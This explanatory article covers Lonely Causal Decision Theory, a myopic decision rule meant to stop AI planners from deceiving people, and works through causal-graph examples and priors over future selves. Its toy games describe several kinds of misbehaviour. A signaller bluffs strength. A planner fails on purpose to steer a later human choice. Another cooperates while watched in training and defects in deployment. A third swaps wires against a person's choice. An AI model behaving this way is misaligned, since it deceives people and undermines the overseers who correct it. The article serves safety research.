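# Acausal influence on a future self through a shared prior

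## A planner that treats other agents as beyond its influence

Acausal influence on a future self through a shared prior is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and in AI safety research that draws on it. It concerns an agent that makes several decisions over time and, at each one, ignores any effect of that choice on the later ones. Such an agent can still carry out a plan of more than one step. If it already expects its later self to do the remaining steps, the first step can be worth taking, and if the later self reasons from the same expectation, the plan goes ahead. That expectation is the shared prior. The influence is called "acausal" because the agent never counts its present decision as a cause of the next one.

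The question arose from "Lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), which Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). A planner that follows LCDT assumes it cannot influence any other agent, including its own later selves. This assumption is false, but Shimi and Hubinger chose it for its effect on the planner's motives.

### Why build in a false assumption

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses this definition: one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief. LCDT targets the first condition. A planner that sees no way to affect anyone's decision has nothing to gain by creating a false belief, so it will not plan to deceive people, though it may still mislead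 them by accident.

Shimi and Hubinger doubted that anyone could define deception in enough detail to cover every case, or that an overseer could reliably spot it in a system smarter than the overseer. So instead of forbidding deception directly, they looked for a broader property that rules it out along with some harmless behaviour. They settled on myopia, which means not choosing present acts for the sake of certain later effects.

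The obvious kind of myopia concerns time. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, calls an agent time-limited myopic when its time discount rate is zero, which here means that it gives no weight to anything after the present step. Such an agent, built to imitate a person, would never imitate badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. An agent could also have a longer fixed horizon, but Shimi and Hubinger had no idea how to choose one long enough for the system to be useful but too short for it to deceive. LCDT instead ignores effects that run through agents and counts all others, however distant.

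### Causal graphs and causal decision theory

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob affects the gas level, the gas level and the igniter affect the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. A chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from the knob to the meat, is called a directed path. To predict the effect of forcing the flame to low, we erase the arrows pointing into the flame, set its value to low, and follow the remaining arrows forward. The meat comes out rarer, but the knob's position doesn't change.

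*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents choices by dividing the variables into three types of node. Decision nodes are variables whose values an agent chooses, utility nodes represent what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes are all the others. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can observe that variable when it chooses.

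In a war game from Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it knows which. It decides whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that decision, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The game's graph has an arrow from the signaller's strength to its decision. The arrow that matters most here connects the two decision nodes, running from the signaller's decision to the opponent's. Strength and both decisions have arrows into the signaller's payoff, while strength and the opponent's decision have arrows into the opponent's payoff.

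Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An act can be evidence of something without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss has no effect on the second. Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival, counts this kind of evidence in an act's favour, while CDT ignores it. On a graph, a CDT planner sets its own decision node directly and follows the arrows forward.

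Suppose a weak signaller uses CDT and faces an opponent that attacks exactly when it sees a retreat. Retreating earns the signaller 1 for the suitable act but brings an attack, for a total of 1. Defending forfeits that point but prevents the attack, for a total of 2. The signaller therefore defends, and the opponent concludes that it is strong. This meets all three parts of the definition of deception.

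### The cutting rule

An LCDT planner makes a decision in five steps.

1. It builds the causal graph of its situation, including the arrows from its own act to what other agents do.
2. It marks the decision nodes, its own and everyone else's.
3. It finds every directed path from its present decision to any other decision node and cuts the last arrow on that path.
4. It fills each cut node from a fixed prior. Another agent's choice may really depend on what the planner does, so the planner takes fixed probabilities for its own decision, averages the other agent's response over them, and treats the result as settled.
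5. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility in the graph that remains, just as CDT would.

The word "last" in step 3 keeps the cut small. A planner deciding whether to write a letter still counts the letter as its own doing and excludes only what the reader decides after reading it.

In the war game, the rule removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's. Suppose the weak signaller's prior gives a probability of 0.3 to its own retreat. The opponent attacks when it sees a retreat, so the filled node is an attack with probability 0.3, whatever the signaller now does. Retreating then looks worth 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and defending looks worth 1.4. The signaller retreats, which is the honest act, but the opponent attacks and the signaller gets 1 instead of the 2.4 it expected. Any other probability would shift both totals by the same amount, so retreating always wins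 by 1. When Sahbane and colleagues trained agents on this game, the signaller learned the deceptive policy with the arrow in place and the honest policy with it removed.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents the method formally closest to LCDT. It cuts an agent's paths to "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, and fills in the values those parts would have had under some default act. The justification is a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that a graph with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Cutting every such path therefore removes the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it as a side effect, and this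 applies equally to LCDT.

LCDT counts the planner's future self among the "other agents", so it also cuts the planner's influence on its own later decisions. A planner choosing on Monday has a separate decision node for Tuesday. Normally, arrows lead there from Monday's act, through memory and through the state in which that act leaves the world. LCDT cuts the last arrow on each of those paths, so Monday's planner assigns the same probabilities to its Tuesday decisions whatever it does on Monday. It can still expect Monday's work to leave a half-built wall for Tuesday, but it can't expect the wall to make its Tuesday self any more likely to work on it. Farquhar and colleagues instead assign the future self the policy the agent currently expects it to follow, and a policy can respond to what the future self finds.

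An LCDT planner sees no point in rewriting its own decision procedure because it treats its later self as beyond its influence. Shimi and Hubinger describe a problem in which a CDT planner does rewrite itself. The planner has to match the output of a simulated adviser, and self-modification would also let it alter the simulation, so it makes the adviser always give the same answer. An LCDT planner would see no benefit in that change. However, it ignores its influence on other agents only when making a decision. Between decisions, it can keep learning an accurate model of the world in which its acts do affect people.

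### Giving up early rewards to shape a later choice

Shimi and Hubinger's Iterated Imitation problem is the test that best separates the two theories. A planner tries to match a human's action over n rounds. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, it knows what the human will do, and a match earns 1. In the last round, a match earns 2n and a miss earns nothing. If the planner has missed in every earlier round, the human in the last round copies the planner's last action. Otherwise, the human picks one of two actions at random.

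With four rounds, the last match is worth 8. A planner that matches whenever it can earns 3 in the early rounds and then has an even chance of 8, for an expected total of 7. A planner that deliberately misses the first three earns nothing in those rounds and then a certain 8. For n rounds, the totals are 2n − 1 and 2n, so missing on purpose earns one point more.

In the first of four rounds, a CDT planner that expects its later self to choose by the same rule compares 7 for matching with 8 for missing, so it misses. In the second round, with one reward already gone, the comparison is 6 against 8, and in the third, 5 against 8. The case for failing gets stronger each round because the planner has fewer early rewards left to lose. EDT also fails on purpose. This is a small model of a behaviour that worries safety researchers, in which a system performs badly for a while because doing so will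 change what a person does later.

For an LCDT planner in the first round, the paths to the last human's choice and to its own later choices end in cut arrows. If C is the expected total that the prior implies for all later rounds, matching now is worth 1 + C and missing is worth C. In the second and third rounds, C has different values but cancels in the same way. The planner matches three times, is indifferent in the fourth round, and ends with an expected 7. The safeguard loses one point, which the designers gladly accept here.

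The full cut seems necessary. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a family of rules, LCDT[N], which lets influence pass through N decision nodes before cutting it off. At N = 0 this is LCDT, and as N grows it approaches CDT. The planner fails on purpose again even at N = 1.

A second problem in the same benchmark is closer to the usual picture of a deceptive AI. The planner moves through a series of situations, first in training, where an overseer watches, and then in deployment, where nobody does. It cannot tell which situation it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Cooperating moves the planner on, and defecting in deployment earns 4. With one situation of each kind, a planner that defects with probability d earns d + 4d(1 − d) on average, which is highest at d = 5/8. (Shimi and Hubinger mention 1/3, but that is the answer to the puzzle their problem adapts, which has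 different rewards.) So a planner that maximizes this average sometimes cooperates for a chance of reaching deployment. LCDT cuts the arrow to the overseer, so the planner concludes that its act makes no difference in training and that defecting in deployment earns 4. It therefore always defects, including in training, where the overseer can see it and correct it.

### What the cut costs

An LCDT planner has no reason to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't affect what they do. Shimi and Hubinger give this example themselves. The loss is serious because if the planner's reward depends on a human approving or disapproving of its answers, it ranks every answer equally. The same problem appears in training in a second game by Sahbane and colleagues. One player sees a number and signals to a partner who must guess it, and the first player is rewarded only through the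 partner's guess. When the causal link between them is cut, all policies are equally good and neither player learns anything. A different safeguard, which tests each candidate policy for deception before allowing it, preserved honest signalling.

Shimi and Hubinger accept the loss because they want to use LCDT planners for the narrower job of simulation, above all of HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who each have the same kind of help. A planner does not need to influence anybody to predict what HCH would output.

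### Which nodes count as agents

Step 2 of the rule assumes that the decision nodes can be identified. The benchmark problems label them, but a planner that has learned its own model of the world needs some way to find them. If it represents a person as machinery with no part that counts as an agent, LCDT cuts no links to that person, and the planner is free to deceive them. This can happen even with a sensible model. Everitt and colleagues draw a content recommender as a graph in which the choice of posts affects the user's opinion, and both affect the user's clicks. The user has no decision node in this graph, so an LCDT planner using it would polarise the user as readily as a CDT planner would.

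Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a partial remedy in *Discovering Agents*. They proved that, under five assumptions, their algorithm labels all and only the decisions in a causal model. One assumption is that an experimenter can make any variable respond to its direct causes in any way, which is reasonable for a simulated game but hard to imagine for a person. The result also starts from a given set of variables, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the verdict depends entirely on that choice: for some systems, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another equally plausible set does not. Work has since moved toward real systems, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites several attempts to measure how goal-directed language-model agents are. But a planner that has to decide which arrows to cut needs a yes or a no, so someone would have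 to choose a threshold for such a measure. Imperfect labels would still suppress some manipulation, as a reply to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* observes, but they would not support a guarantee.

### When the prior matters

Step 4 is the least finished part of the rule. Shimi and Hubinger say it is unclear how to compute a planner's prior over its own decisions. They also leave open whether the prior may take account of events before the decision in question, and whether a planner can coherently believe both that it has burned someone's kite and that the person may keep flying it. They were not very concerned about these questions because the prior does not affect what an LCDT planner does in their benchmark problems.

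The shared prior can affect this planner's choice only if two conditions hold. The planner must be able to affect some future variable along a path with no agent on it, and some agent in the planner's causal future must affect that same variable. If the first condition fails, this planner treats its act as having no effect on the variable, so the prior gives it no reason to prefer one act over another. If the second fails, the variable does not depend on any choice that the prior describes. In Iterated Imitation, the early choices affect the final reward only through agents, so the first condition fails for that reward.

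Meeting both conditions is not enough for the prior to change a decision. The war game meets them because the signaller's payoff depends directly on its own act and also on the opponent's later decision, but these two contributions add up, so the prior drops out of the comparison. The prior can change a decision only if the value of the present act depends on what the other agent does later, and that agent can be the planner's own later self. Shimi and Hubinger noted an exception of this kind, in which an LCDT planner starts a paperclip factory because its prior makes it likely that its later self will keep working on it.

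## How a present action can serve an outcome that later actions must complete

Shimi and Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes the paperclip factory in a few sentences, without numbers. In the smallest version of the story, the planner decides today whether to start the factory, and its later self decides next week whether to finish it.

### The two-decision graph

Six arrows are enough to draw this situation:

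- The first decision affects the building site, which ends up with either a half-built factory or nothing on it.
- The first decision also affects utility directly, because starting costs money.
- The site affects the later decision, because the later self sees what is there.
- The site affects whether a finished factory ever exists, because nobody can finish a factory that nobody started.
- The later decision affects whether a finished factory ever exists.
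- The finished factory affects utility.

The only directed path from the first decision to the later one goes through the site. LCDT cuts the arrow from the site to the later decision but keeps the arrow from the site to the finished factory, because no decision node lies on that route. The planner therefore still counts the finished factory as something it can affect, and the later self's choice also affects it, so both conditions for the prior to matter hold.

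Under the cutting rule, an LCDT planner will still influence variables downstream of another agent's decision, as long as the influence doesn't pass through that agent. Hubinger clarified this after a commenter took the rule to mean that the planner sees no influence on anything that comes after another agent's decision. The finished factory is downstream of the later self's decision, but the planner can also influence it through the site.

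The incentive theorem from the previous section gives the same answer. It covers graphs with a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note that assigning policies to the later decisions turns a graph with several decisions into a graph with one. LCDT does something similar when it gives the later decision fixed probabilities. In the resulting graph, a directed path runs from the first decision to utility through the site but not through the later decision, so the planner can have an incentive to control the site but has none to control the later decision.

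### When starting is worth the cost

Suppose starting a factory costs 1, finishing it costs nothing, and a finished factory is worth 10. The planner assigns probability q to its later self finishing. If the planner doesn't start, it gets 0 whatever its later self chooses, because there is nothing to finish. If it starts, its expected payoff is 10q − 1, which is above 0 when q is above 0.1. The planner therefore starts at q = 0.5, where the expected payoff is 4, but not at q = 0.05, where it is −0.5.

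Shimi and Hubinger write that the effect needs "a very specific prior", in which the planner strongly believes it will do its later part. But with these payoffs, a belief of 11% is enough. The threshold is the cost of the first step divided by the value of the finished factory, so a strong belief is necessary only when the first step is expensive relative to that value. If the first step cost 9, q would have to exceed 0.9.

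The prior matters here because each step is worthless without the other. If each decision instead produced a separate workshop that was useful on its own, q would not affect the comparison, just as the prior did not in the war game.

An LCDT planner in this position also has a reason to "make the world easier for its future self", as Shimi and Hubinger put it, but not to motivate that self. Suppose q = 0.5 and an attempt to finish succeeds 60% of the time. Starting is then worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. Leaving good tools on the site lowers the payoff by 1 but raises the success rate to 90%. Starting is then worth 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the planner leaves the tools. It could also leave a reminder that would lower the payoff by 0.1 and make its later self certain to try. A CDT planner would value starting with the reminder, but without the tools, at 6 − 1.1 = 4.9, so it would leave the reminder.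 An LCDT planner keeps q at 0.5 and values the same plan at 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it expects without the reminder, so it doesn't leave one.

### When the only route runs through another agent

In Iterated Imitation, an agent can also accept an early loss in exchange for a large final reward, but there the early action can lead to the reward only through other decisions, so an LCDT planner doesn't accept the loss.

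No prior can make up for this. In a four-round game, the prior most favourable to the plan makes the planner certain that it misses in all three early rounds. The last human then copies the planner for certain, and the planner expects the full final reward of 8 for an unbroken run of misses. But it expects that 8 whatever it does in the first round, so it values matching at 1 + 8 and missing at 0 + 8. It therefore matches, which breaks the run that the reward depends on.

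The result is the same if the payoff depends on a person's decision. Suppose a human inspector looks at the site after the later self has acted and decides whether to pay the planner 10, and the factory has no other value to the planner. LCDT cuts the arrow into the inspector's decision and gives the inspector a fixed probability, a, of paying. Starting is then worth 10a − 1, and not starting is worth 10a. The planner doesn't start even if a is 1, because it assumes that a factory can't make payment more likely. Shimi makes this point in the comments, saying that the link to building the factory must have no agent in it.

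A different kind of approval leaves the incentive in place. Suppose the factory cannot run without a permit from the inspector, so the planner gets 10 only if the factory exists and has its permit. The route from the site to the finished factory to utility still contains no agent. The permit enters the calculation as one more fixed probability, a, and starting is worth 10qa − 1. With q = 0.8 and a = 0.5, that is 3, so the planner starts building, though it makes no effort to win the permit. Shimi and Hubinger say that the effect occurs "as long as the result/utility doesn't depend on another agent", which is stricter than their own rule implies. The incentive disappears only when every route from the planner's act to the payoff passes through somebody's decision, so a human veto over a factory that pays off directly only lowers the chance of the payoff.

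Replacing the inspector with a machine also restores the incentive. Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar agent designs, points out in his reply to the proposal that an LCDT planner may perform very well if its reward comes from a sensor that its model doesn't treat as an agent. A sensor that counts paperclips would give the planner a reason to start the factory.

The later decision doesn't have to belong to the planner. Another commenter imagines a person about to press one of two buttons, and a planner that can swap the wires behind them. LCDT stops the planner from counting any influence on which button the person presses, but the planner can still change the wiring directly. If it expects the person to press A with probability 0.9 and wants the result that B would normally produce, swapping the wires raises its chance of getting that result from 0.1 to 0.9, and the person gets a result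 they didn't choose. Shimi replied that he hadn't thought of this situation. His first reaction was that the planner would swap the wires openly, since it believes that nothing it does could affect an observer. The commenter preferred the weaker claim that the planner wouldn't spend any effort hiding the swap, and thought this acceptable because active deception is the main worry.

### What the planner believes and what happens

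The planner assumes its later self will finish with probability q, whether or not a half-built factory exists. In reality, the later self looks at the site. If a half-built factory stands there, finishing brings 10, walking away brings nothing, and the 1 already spent is gone either way, so it finishes. If the site is empty, choosing to finish achieves nothing. The first decision therefore strongly affects the later one, through the causal arrow that LCDT removed.

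The planner's choice depends on q, but the result depends on r, the real probability that its later self finishes a factory it finds half built. The four combinations below show how far q and r can differ.

| q, the planner's expectation | r, the real probability | What starting looks worth | What the planner does | Real expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | starts | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | starts | −1 |
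| 0.05 | 1 | −0.5 | doesn't start | 0, where starting would have brought 9 |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | doesn't start | 0 |

The probability q is a belief in the sense that an LCDT planner acts on it, even though the planner may know that its later self will respond to the site. Hubinger says that the planner should be aware that these causal chains exist but shouldn't care about them. Shimi adds that the planner decides using only the graph that remains after the cut, so its knowledge of the missing arrow doesn't affect its decision.

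Joe Collman, another commenter, gave an extreme example of the gap between belief and fact. An LCDT planner might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will give the same output regardless. If deletion saves 0.5 in the factory example, the planner values starting and then deleting itself at 10q − 0.5, which beats starting alone at 10q − 1 for every q. It actually gets −0.5, because nobody will finish the factory. Hubinger wasn't troubled by this, because the planner would also delete itself in training, where people could see the fault and correct it. That is a fair defence of LCDT as a safeguard against deception, but the example still shows that a planner can rely on its later self to complete a plan while destroying that later self.

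### In what sense this is influence, and in what sense it is acausal

The planner's first act influences its later self through ordinary causation, by leaving a half-built factory that the later self responds to. An outside observer would see a system carrying out a two-step plan and could explain it without any unusual theory.

The word "acausal" applies only to how the planner reasons about the link between the two decisions. The planner also counts a causal effect on the factory, and would have no reason to start without it. But in its calculation, the two decisions are coordinated only because it already assigned a high enough probability to the later one.

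A variant of the example isolates this part of the reasoning by hiding the site behind a fence and removing the later self's memory of the first decision, so the later self cannot tell whether anyone has started. It can still order the finishing work, which now subtracts 1 from the payoff and adds 10 if there is a half-built factory behind the fence. It orders the work if it assigns a probability above 0.1 to the factory being there. The planner starts if it assigns a probability above 0.1 to its later self ordering the work. When both probabilities are high enough, the factory gets built, even though the first decision has no effect on the second. CDT and LCDT recommend the same actions here because LCDT has no causal arrow between the decisions to cut. At an open site, LCDT does cut that arrow, so an LCDT planner reasons as if the fence were there.

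With an open site and only two decisions, the later self doesn't need a prior, because finishing is the last step and brings the benefit immediately. The prior has to be shared only in longer plans, where each later self except the last must also rely on the selves that follow it.

### Byrnes's two priors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, restated the mechanism in a comment and asked whether he had understood it. He contrasted two designs. In one, the planner has a prior on which it will do nothing at all after the present decision, until the end of time, and it never updates away from that prior. Such a planner doesn't attempt plans of more than one step. In the other, the planner expects to make its future decisions with an algorithm similar to the one it is using now. It then takes the first step of a longer plan, "secure in the knowledge that it will later proceed to the next step".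 Shimi answered that this explanation was "spot on", and added his condition that no agent may stand on the link to building the factory. (Byrnes also worried about what the do-nothing prior would cost in capability.)

In the factory example, the do-nothing prior sets q to 0, so starting looks worth −1. The other prior seems to set q to 1, because a later self that chooses by the same rule will finish a factory worth 10, so starting looks worth 9. Two planners with the same goal, decision rule and opportunities therefore act differently, one starting the factory and the other not, because they expect different things of themselves.

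But expecting to go on deciding as now gives the planner a policy rather than a probability: finish if there is a half-built factory, and otherwise don't. Whether the later self finishes under that policy depends on what the planner does today, and LCDT removes this dependence. If the planner follows the rule literally, it averages the later self's response over a prior on its own present decision. If that prior gives 0.3 to starting, the later self finishes with probability 0.3, and starting looks worth 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, although it would really bring 9. If the prior gives 0.05 to starting, starting looks worth −0.5, so the planner doesn't start, even though it knows that its later self would certainly finish a factory it had started.

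The related method of Farquhar and colleagues avoids the average when it leaves the link to the later self intact. The later self's expected policy can then respond to the site, so starting is worth the full 9. If the designer declared the later decision off limits, the value of starting would depend on the chosen default act, much as it depends on the prior in LCDT. With "don't start" as the default, the method assumes the later self finds an empty site, so it values starting at −1. With "start" as the default, it values starting at 9.

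Designers can sometimes give an agent grounds for its expectation about its later actions. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. Such a model has no reason to try hard on a forecast that nobody can check for three months. Arun proposes breaking the forecast into a chain. For an election on November 7, the model predicts in August what it will predict in September about its October forecast. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the result. The developers reward the August and September answers for how closely each matches the next month's answer, and the October answer for how closely it matches the result.

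The chain resembles the factory because the model's score depends directly on its current answer and also on its later one. Its best answer in August therefore depends on what it expects its later self to say. If it expects that self to be accurate, it should give its honest estimate of the election. Arun argues that it has reason to expect accuracy, since its later self would have an incentive to avoid any mistake it can foresee now, provided the later self is equally able to spot it. An expected bias can pass down the chain in the same way, although training on the comparisons would penalise it.

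The arrangement depends on the model believing that the developers will deliver the later rewards. If it thinks it is only being tested and will never receive them, it has no reason to be accurate and may give whatever answer looks best at the time.

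## Which priors make the first step worthwhile

Shimi and Hubinger suggested characterising the priors that permit plans like the paperclip factory as a possible first step towards ruling such plans out, but *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* doesn't attempt this. The conditions below are original derivations from the cutting rule, and the payoffs are illustrative unless attributed to a source.

### The general condition

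Let x stand for everything that later selves and other agents do after the present decision. U(start, x) is the planner's utility if it starts and x follows. U(wait, x) is its utility if it waits and the same x follows. The prior gives each x a probability p(x), and because of the cut that probability is the same for starting and for waiting. The planner therefore starts when

Σ p(x) × [U(start, x) − U(wait, x)] > 0,

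where Σ means the sum over every possible x. The bracket is the gain from starting if x follows. In the factory example the gain is 9 if the later self finishes and −1 if it doesn't, so the sum is 9q − (1 − q), or 10q − 1 as before.

The prior affects whether the planner starts only if the gain is positive for some later courses of action x and not for others. If a half-built factory were worth 5 as a warehouse, for example, the gain would be 9 or 4, so the planner would start under any prior, even the do-nothing prior.

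The condition is also linear, meaning that each probability appears only once, multiplied by a fixed number. So the priors that permit the first step all lie on one side of a flat boundary. This boundary is the point q = 0.1 when there are two later courses of action, and a straight line across the triangle of possible priors when there are three. Any blend of two priors that permit the first step therefore permits it too.

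One number may not be enough to describe the prior if the later self has a third option. Suppose that next week it could also hire a contractor to deliver a complete factory, and that the contractor would charge 0.8 for the first stage if nobody had built it. If the later self hires the contractor, the total is 10 − 1 = 9 when the planner starts today and 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 when the planner waits, so the gain from starting is −0.2.

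Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.05 to its later self finishing a half-built factory without hiring anyone. If the other 0.95 goes to hiring, starting is worth 0.26 more than waiting, so the planner starts. If the 0.95 goes to doing nothing, starting is worth 0.5 less, so it waits. More confidence in the later self can also lead the planner to wait. If it is certain that its later self will hire, it waits because the job will get done more cheaply if it doesn't start the factory.

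### When the prior drops out

In the war game, the prior did not matter because the present and later decisions contributed to utility separately. In the general condition, a separate later contribution cancels inside the bracket, so the gain is the same for every x and the average gain does not depend on the weights.

In a hiring game from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a worker decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. It sees the worker's education, but not whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. An offer adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. If the system hires only graduates, a CDT worker gains 4 by going if hard-working and 3 if lazy. An LCDT worker instead gives the offer the same probability h whether or not it goes, so a hard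 worker compares 5h − 1 with 5h and stays at home for every h, including 1.

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, developed a general test for whether one decision depends on another. A decision rule specifies how likely an agent is to take each action given each thing it might observe. One decision "strategically relies" on another if some rule for the first is optimal given one rule for the second but not given a different one. The test considers only the utility nodes downstream of the first decision, since that decision can't change any others. It then checks whether the second decision's rule could still affect those nodes once the first decider's action and observations are known.

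If the rule couldn't affect those nodes, the first decision doesn't rely on the second, whatever the payoffs. If it could, Koller and Milch prove only that some set of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph would make the first decision rely on the second.

In the hiring game, the test's result after LCDT's cut depends on how we draw the worker's payoff. If we draw it as two nodes, one for the cost of university and one for the value of an offer, only the cost is downstream of the worker's decision. The hiring system can't affect that cost, so the test rules out reliance. If we instead draw a single node for the total payoff, with arrows from both decisions, reliance is possible under the test, although no payoff has changed. Shimi and Hubinger's two conditions have the same limitation, because they also depend only on which arrows exist, not on the payoffs.

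### Plans with many steps

Suppose a plan has n steps, each step costs c, and the plan pays V only if the planner completes all of them. The planner expects its later selves to take each remaining step with probability q, independently of the others. Assume for now that a later self that takes a step pays for it whether or not the earlier steps are in place. The later costs are then the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel. The planner takes the first step when

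qⁿ⁻¹ × V > c.

With V = 100 and c = 1, q must be above 0.01 for a two-step plan, about 0.60 for a ten-step plan, and about 0.955 for a hundred-step plan. Shimi and Hubinger's description of the prior as "very specific" therefore fits a long plan of independent steps much better than the two-step factory.

The formula also gives the longest plan that a planner with a given q would begin. This is seven steps at q = 0.5 and 44 at q = 0.9. Raising the payoff V a hundredfold, to 10,000, only doubles the longest plan at q = 0.5, to 14 steps.

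The first step is the hardest to justify because the most steps remain after it. In the ten-step plan, the fifth step needs q above about 0.40, and the ninth needs only 0.01. The tenth doesn't depend on q, since taking it loses 1 and gains 100 immediately. If q is high enough for the first step and every later self reasons from the same q, no later self will have a reason to stop.

A planner with q = 0.5 won't begin the ten-step plan. But if somebody else completes the first three steps, it will take the fourth and go on to complete the plan, because the fourth step then has an expected value of 100 × 0.5⁶, or about 1.6, and a cost of 1. So the fact that a planner never begins long projects is weak evidence about what it would do with a project already under way.

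The threshold for q also depends on how finely the designer divides the planner's activity into decisions. Byrnes thinks of reasoning itself as a sequence of many steps, and described a do-nothing prior that takes effect a tenth of a second from now. At ten decisions a second, an hour of thought contains 36,000 decisions. Even if the conclusion is worth a million times the effort of one step, the planner will begin only if q is above about 0.9996.

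That figure seems demanding because it comes from treating 36,000 moments of attention as independent events. In the examples with V = 100 and c = 1, the probability of completing all the later steps only has to exceed 1%, however many steps there are.

### Independent and correlated steps

If q = 0.5 in the ten-step plan and the nine later steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002. The expected payoff is about 0.2, less than the cost of 1, so the planner doesn't start.

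Now suppose the planner thinks it is equally likely to be an agent that finishes everything or one that finishes nothing. Each later step still has a probability of 0.5, so the probabilities of individual steps don't distinguish this case from the previous one. But the chance of completing all nine is now also 0.5, so the expected payoff is 50 and the planner starts.

Even a small probability of correlation is enough to make the first step worthwhile. Suppose the planner assigns a 2% probability to a single trait settling all nine steps, again with even odds, and 98% to the steps being independent. The expected payoff is then 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 1.2, so the planner starts.

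A planner's uncertainty about its own reliability also produces correlation between steps. Suppose the planner believes that it has some fixed rate of follow-through, but treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each later step again has a probability of 0.5. The chance of completing all nine is the average of the ninth power of the rate, which is 1/10, so the expected payoff is 10 and the planner starts. For a plan of n steps, the chance of completing all the later steps is 1/n, so the planner starts whenever V is greater than nc. This is also the condition for the whole plan to bring in more than it costs, even though the planner's calculation leaves out the later costs.

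Correlation can also lower the chance of finishing the plan. A planner might be sure that it will skip exactly one of the nine later steps, without knowing which. It then sees a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89, that it will take any given later step, but a probability of 0 that it will finish the plan, so it doesn't start.

These examples are close to the limits of what correlation can do. If each later step has probability q, the chance of completing all nine is at most q and at least 1 − 9(1 − q). It equals the lower bound when the planner never skips more than one step. In the ten-step plan, the planner therefore never starts when q is 0.01 or less and always starts when q is above 0.89. Between those values, the decision also depends on how the steps are correlated.

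Whether an LCDT planner can hold a correlated prior depends on where the correlation comes from. Koller and Milch give an example with the same structure as the factory. Alice is thinking of poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks the sea view from a patio she may build later. Bob can see whether the tree is sick and may call a tree doctor. When Alice decides about the patio, she knows whether a doctor has come.

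Suppose poisoning the tree lowers Alice's utility by 1, a poisoned tree dies unless a doctor comes, and the view without the tree is worth 10 to her if she has a patio. She gives a probability of 0.3 to no doctor coming, and expects to build the patio in exactly that case. The expected utility of poisoning is then 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. But a directed path runs from the poisoning through the sick tree and the doctor to the patio decision, and LCDT cuts the last arrow, from the doctor to the patio decision. If it then treats the two later decisions as independent, with a 0.3 chance of no doctor and a 0.3 chance of a patio, the chance of both drops to 0.09. The expected utility of poisoning becomes 10 × 0.09 − 1 = −0.1, so Alice leaves the tree alone.

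In the ten-step plan, the cut also removes any correlation that arises from each later self seeing the previous one's work. It doesn't remove correlation that comes from something settled before the present decision, such as a lasting trait of the planner, because no path leads from the decision back to the trait. The present act would be evidence about the trait, but LCDT ignores such evidence, as CDT does. So the planner that gives even odds to being a finisher can keep its prior.

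Shimi and Hubinger considered Symmetric CDT, a variant that cuts the links between all decisions, but rejected it because it can't represent other agents interacting. Applied literally, LCDT can represent interactions only among agents that the planner's decision can't affect, such as the simulated people in HCH. It can't represent interactions among the planner's later selves, because the decision can affect all of them.

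### Costs that fall on later selves

The n-step formula assumes that the later costs cancel, and this can lead the planner to choose a plan that loses overall. Suppose instead that finishing the factory means hiring a contractor who charges a flat fee of 9.5, even if there is nothing on the site to finish. The whole plan costs 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 and brings in 10, so it loses 0.5 compared with doing nothing.

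With q = 0.5, an LCDT planner values starting at 0.5 × (10 − 9.5) − 1 = −0.75. It values waiting at −0.5 × 9.5 = −4.75, because it assigns the same 0.5 probability to its later self paying the contractor even if the site is empty. The difference is 4, the same as when finishing was free, so the planner starts. The later self then finds a half-built factory and pays 9.5 to finish it, because the finished factory is worth 10. The two decisions together lose 0.5, although each looked sensible to the self that made it.

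The planner avoids the mistake if the contractor charges only for work done. Waiting is now worth 0, because the later self pays nothing if the site is empty. Starting is worth q × (10 − 9.5) − 1, which is negative for every q, so the planner doesn't start. With a fee of 5, the planner would start if q were above 0.2, whereas under the flat fee the planner would start if q were above 0.1.

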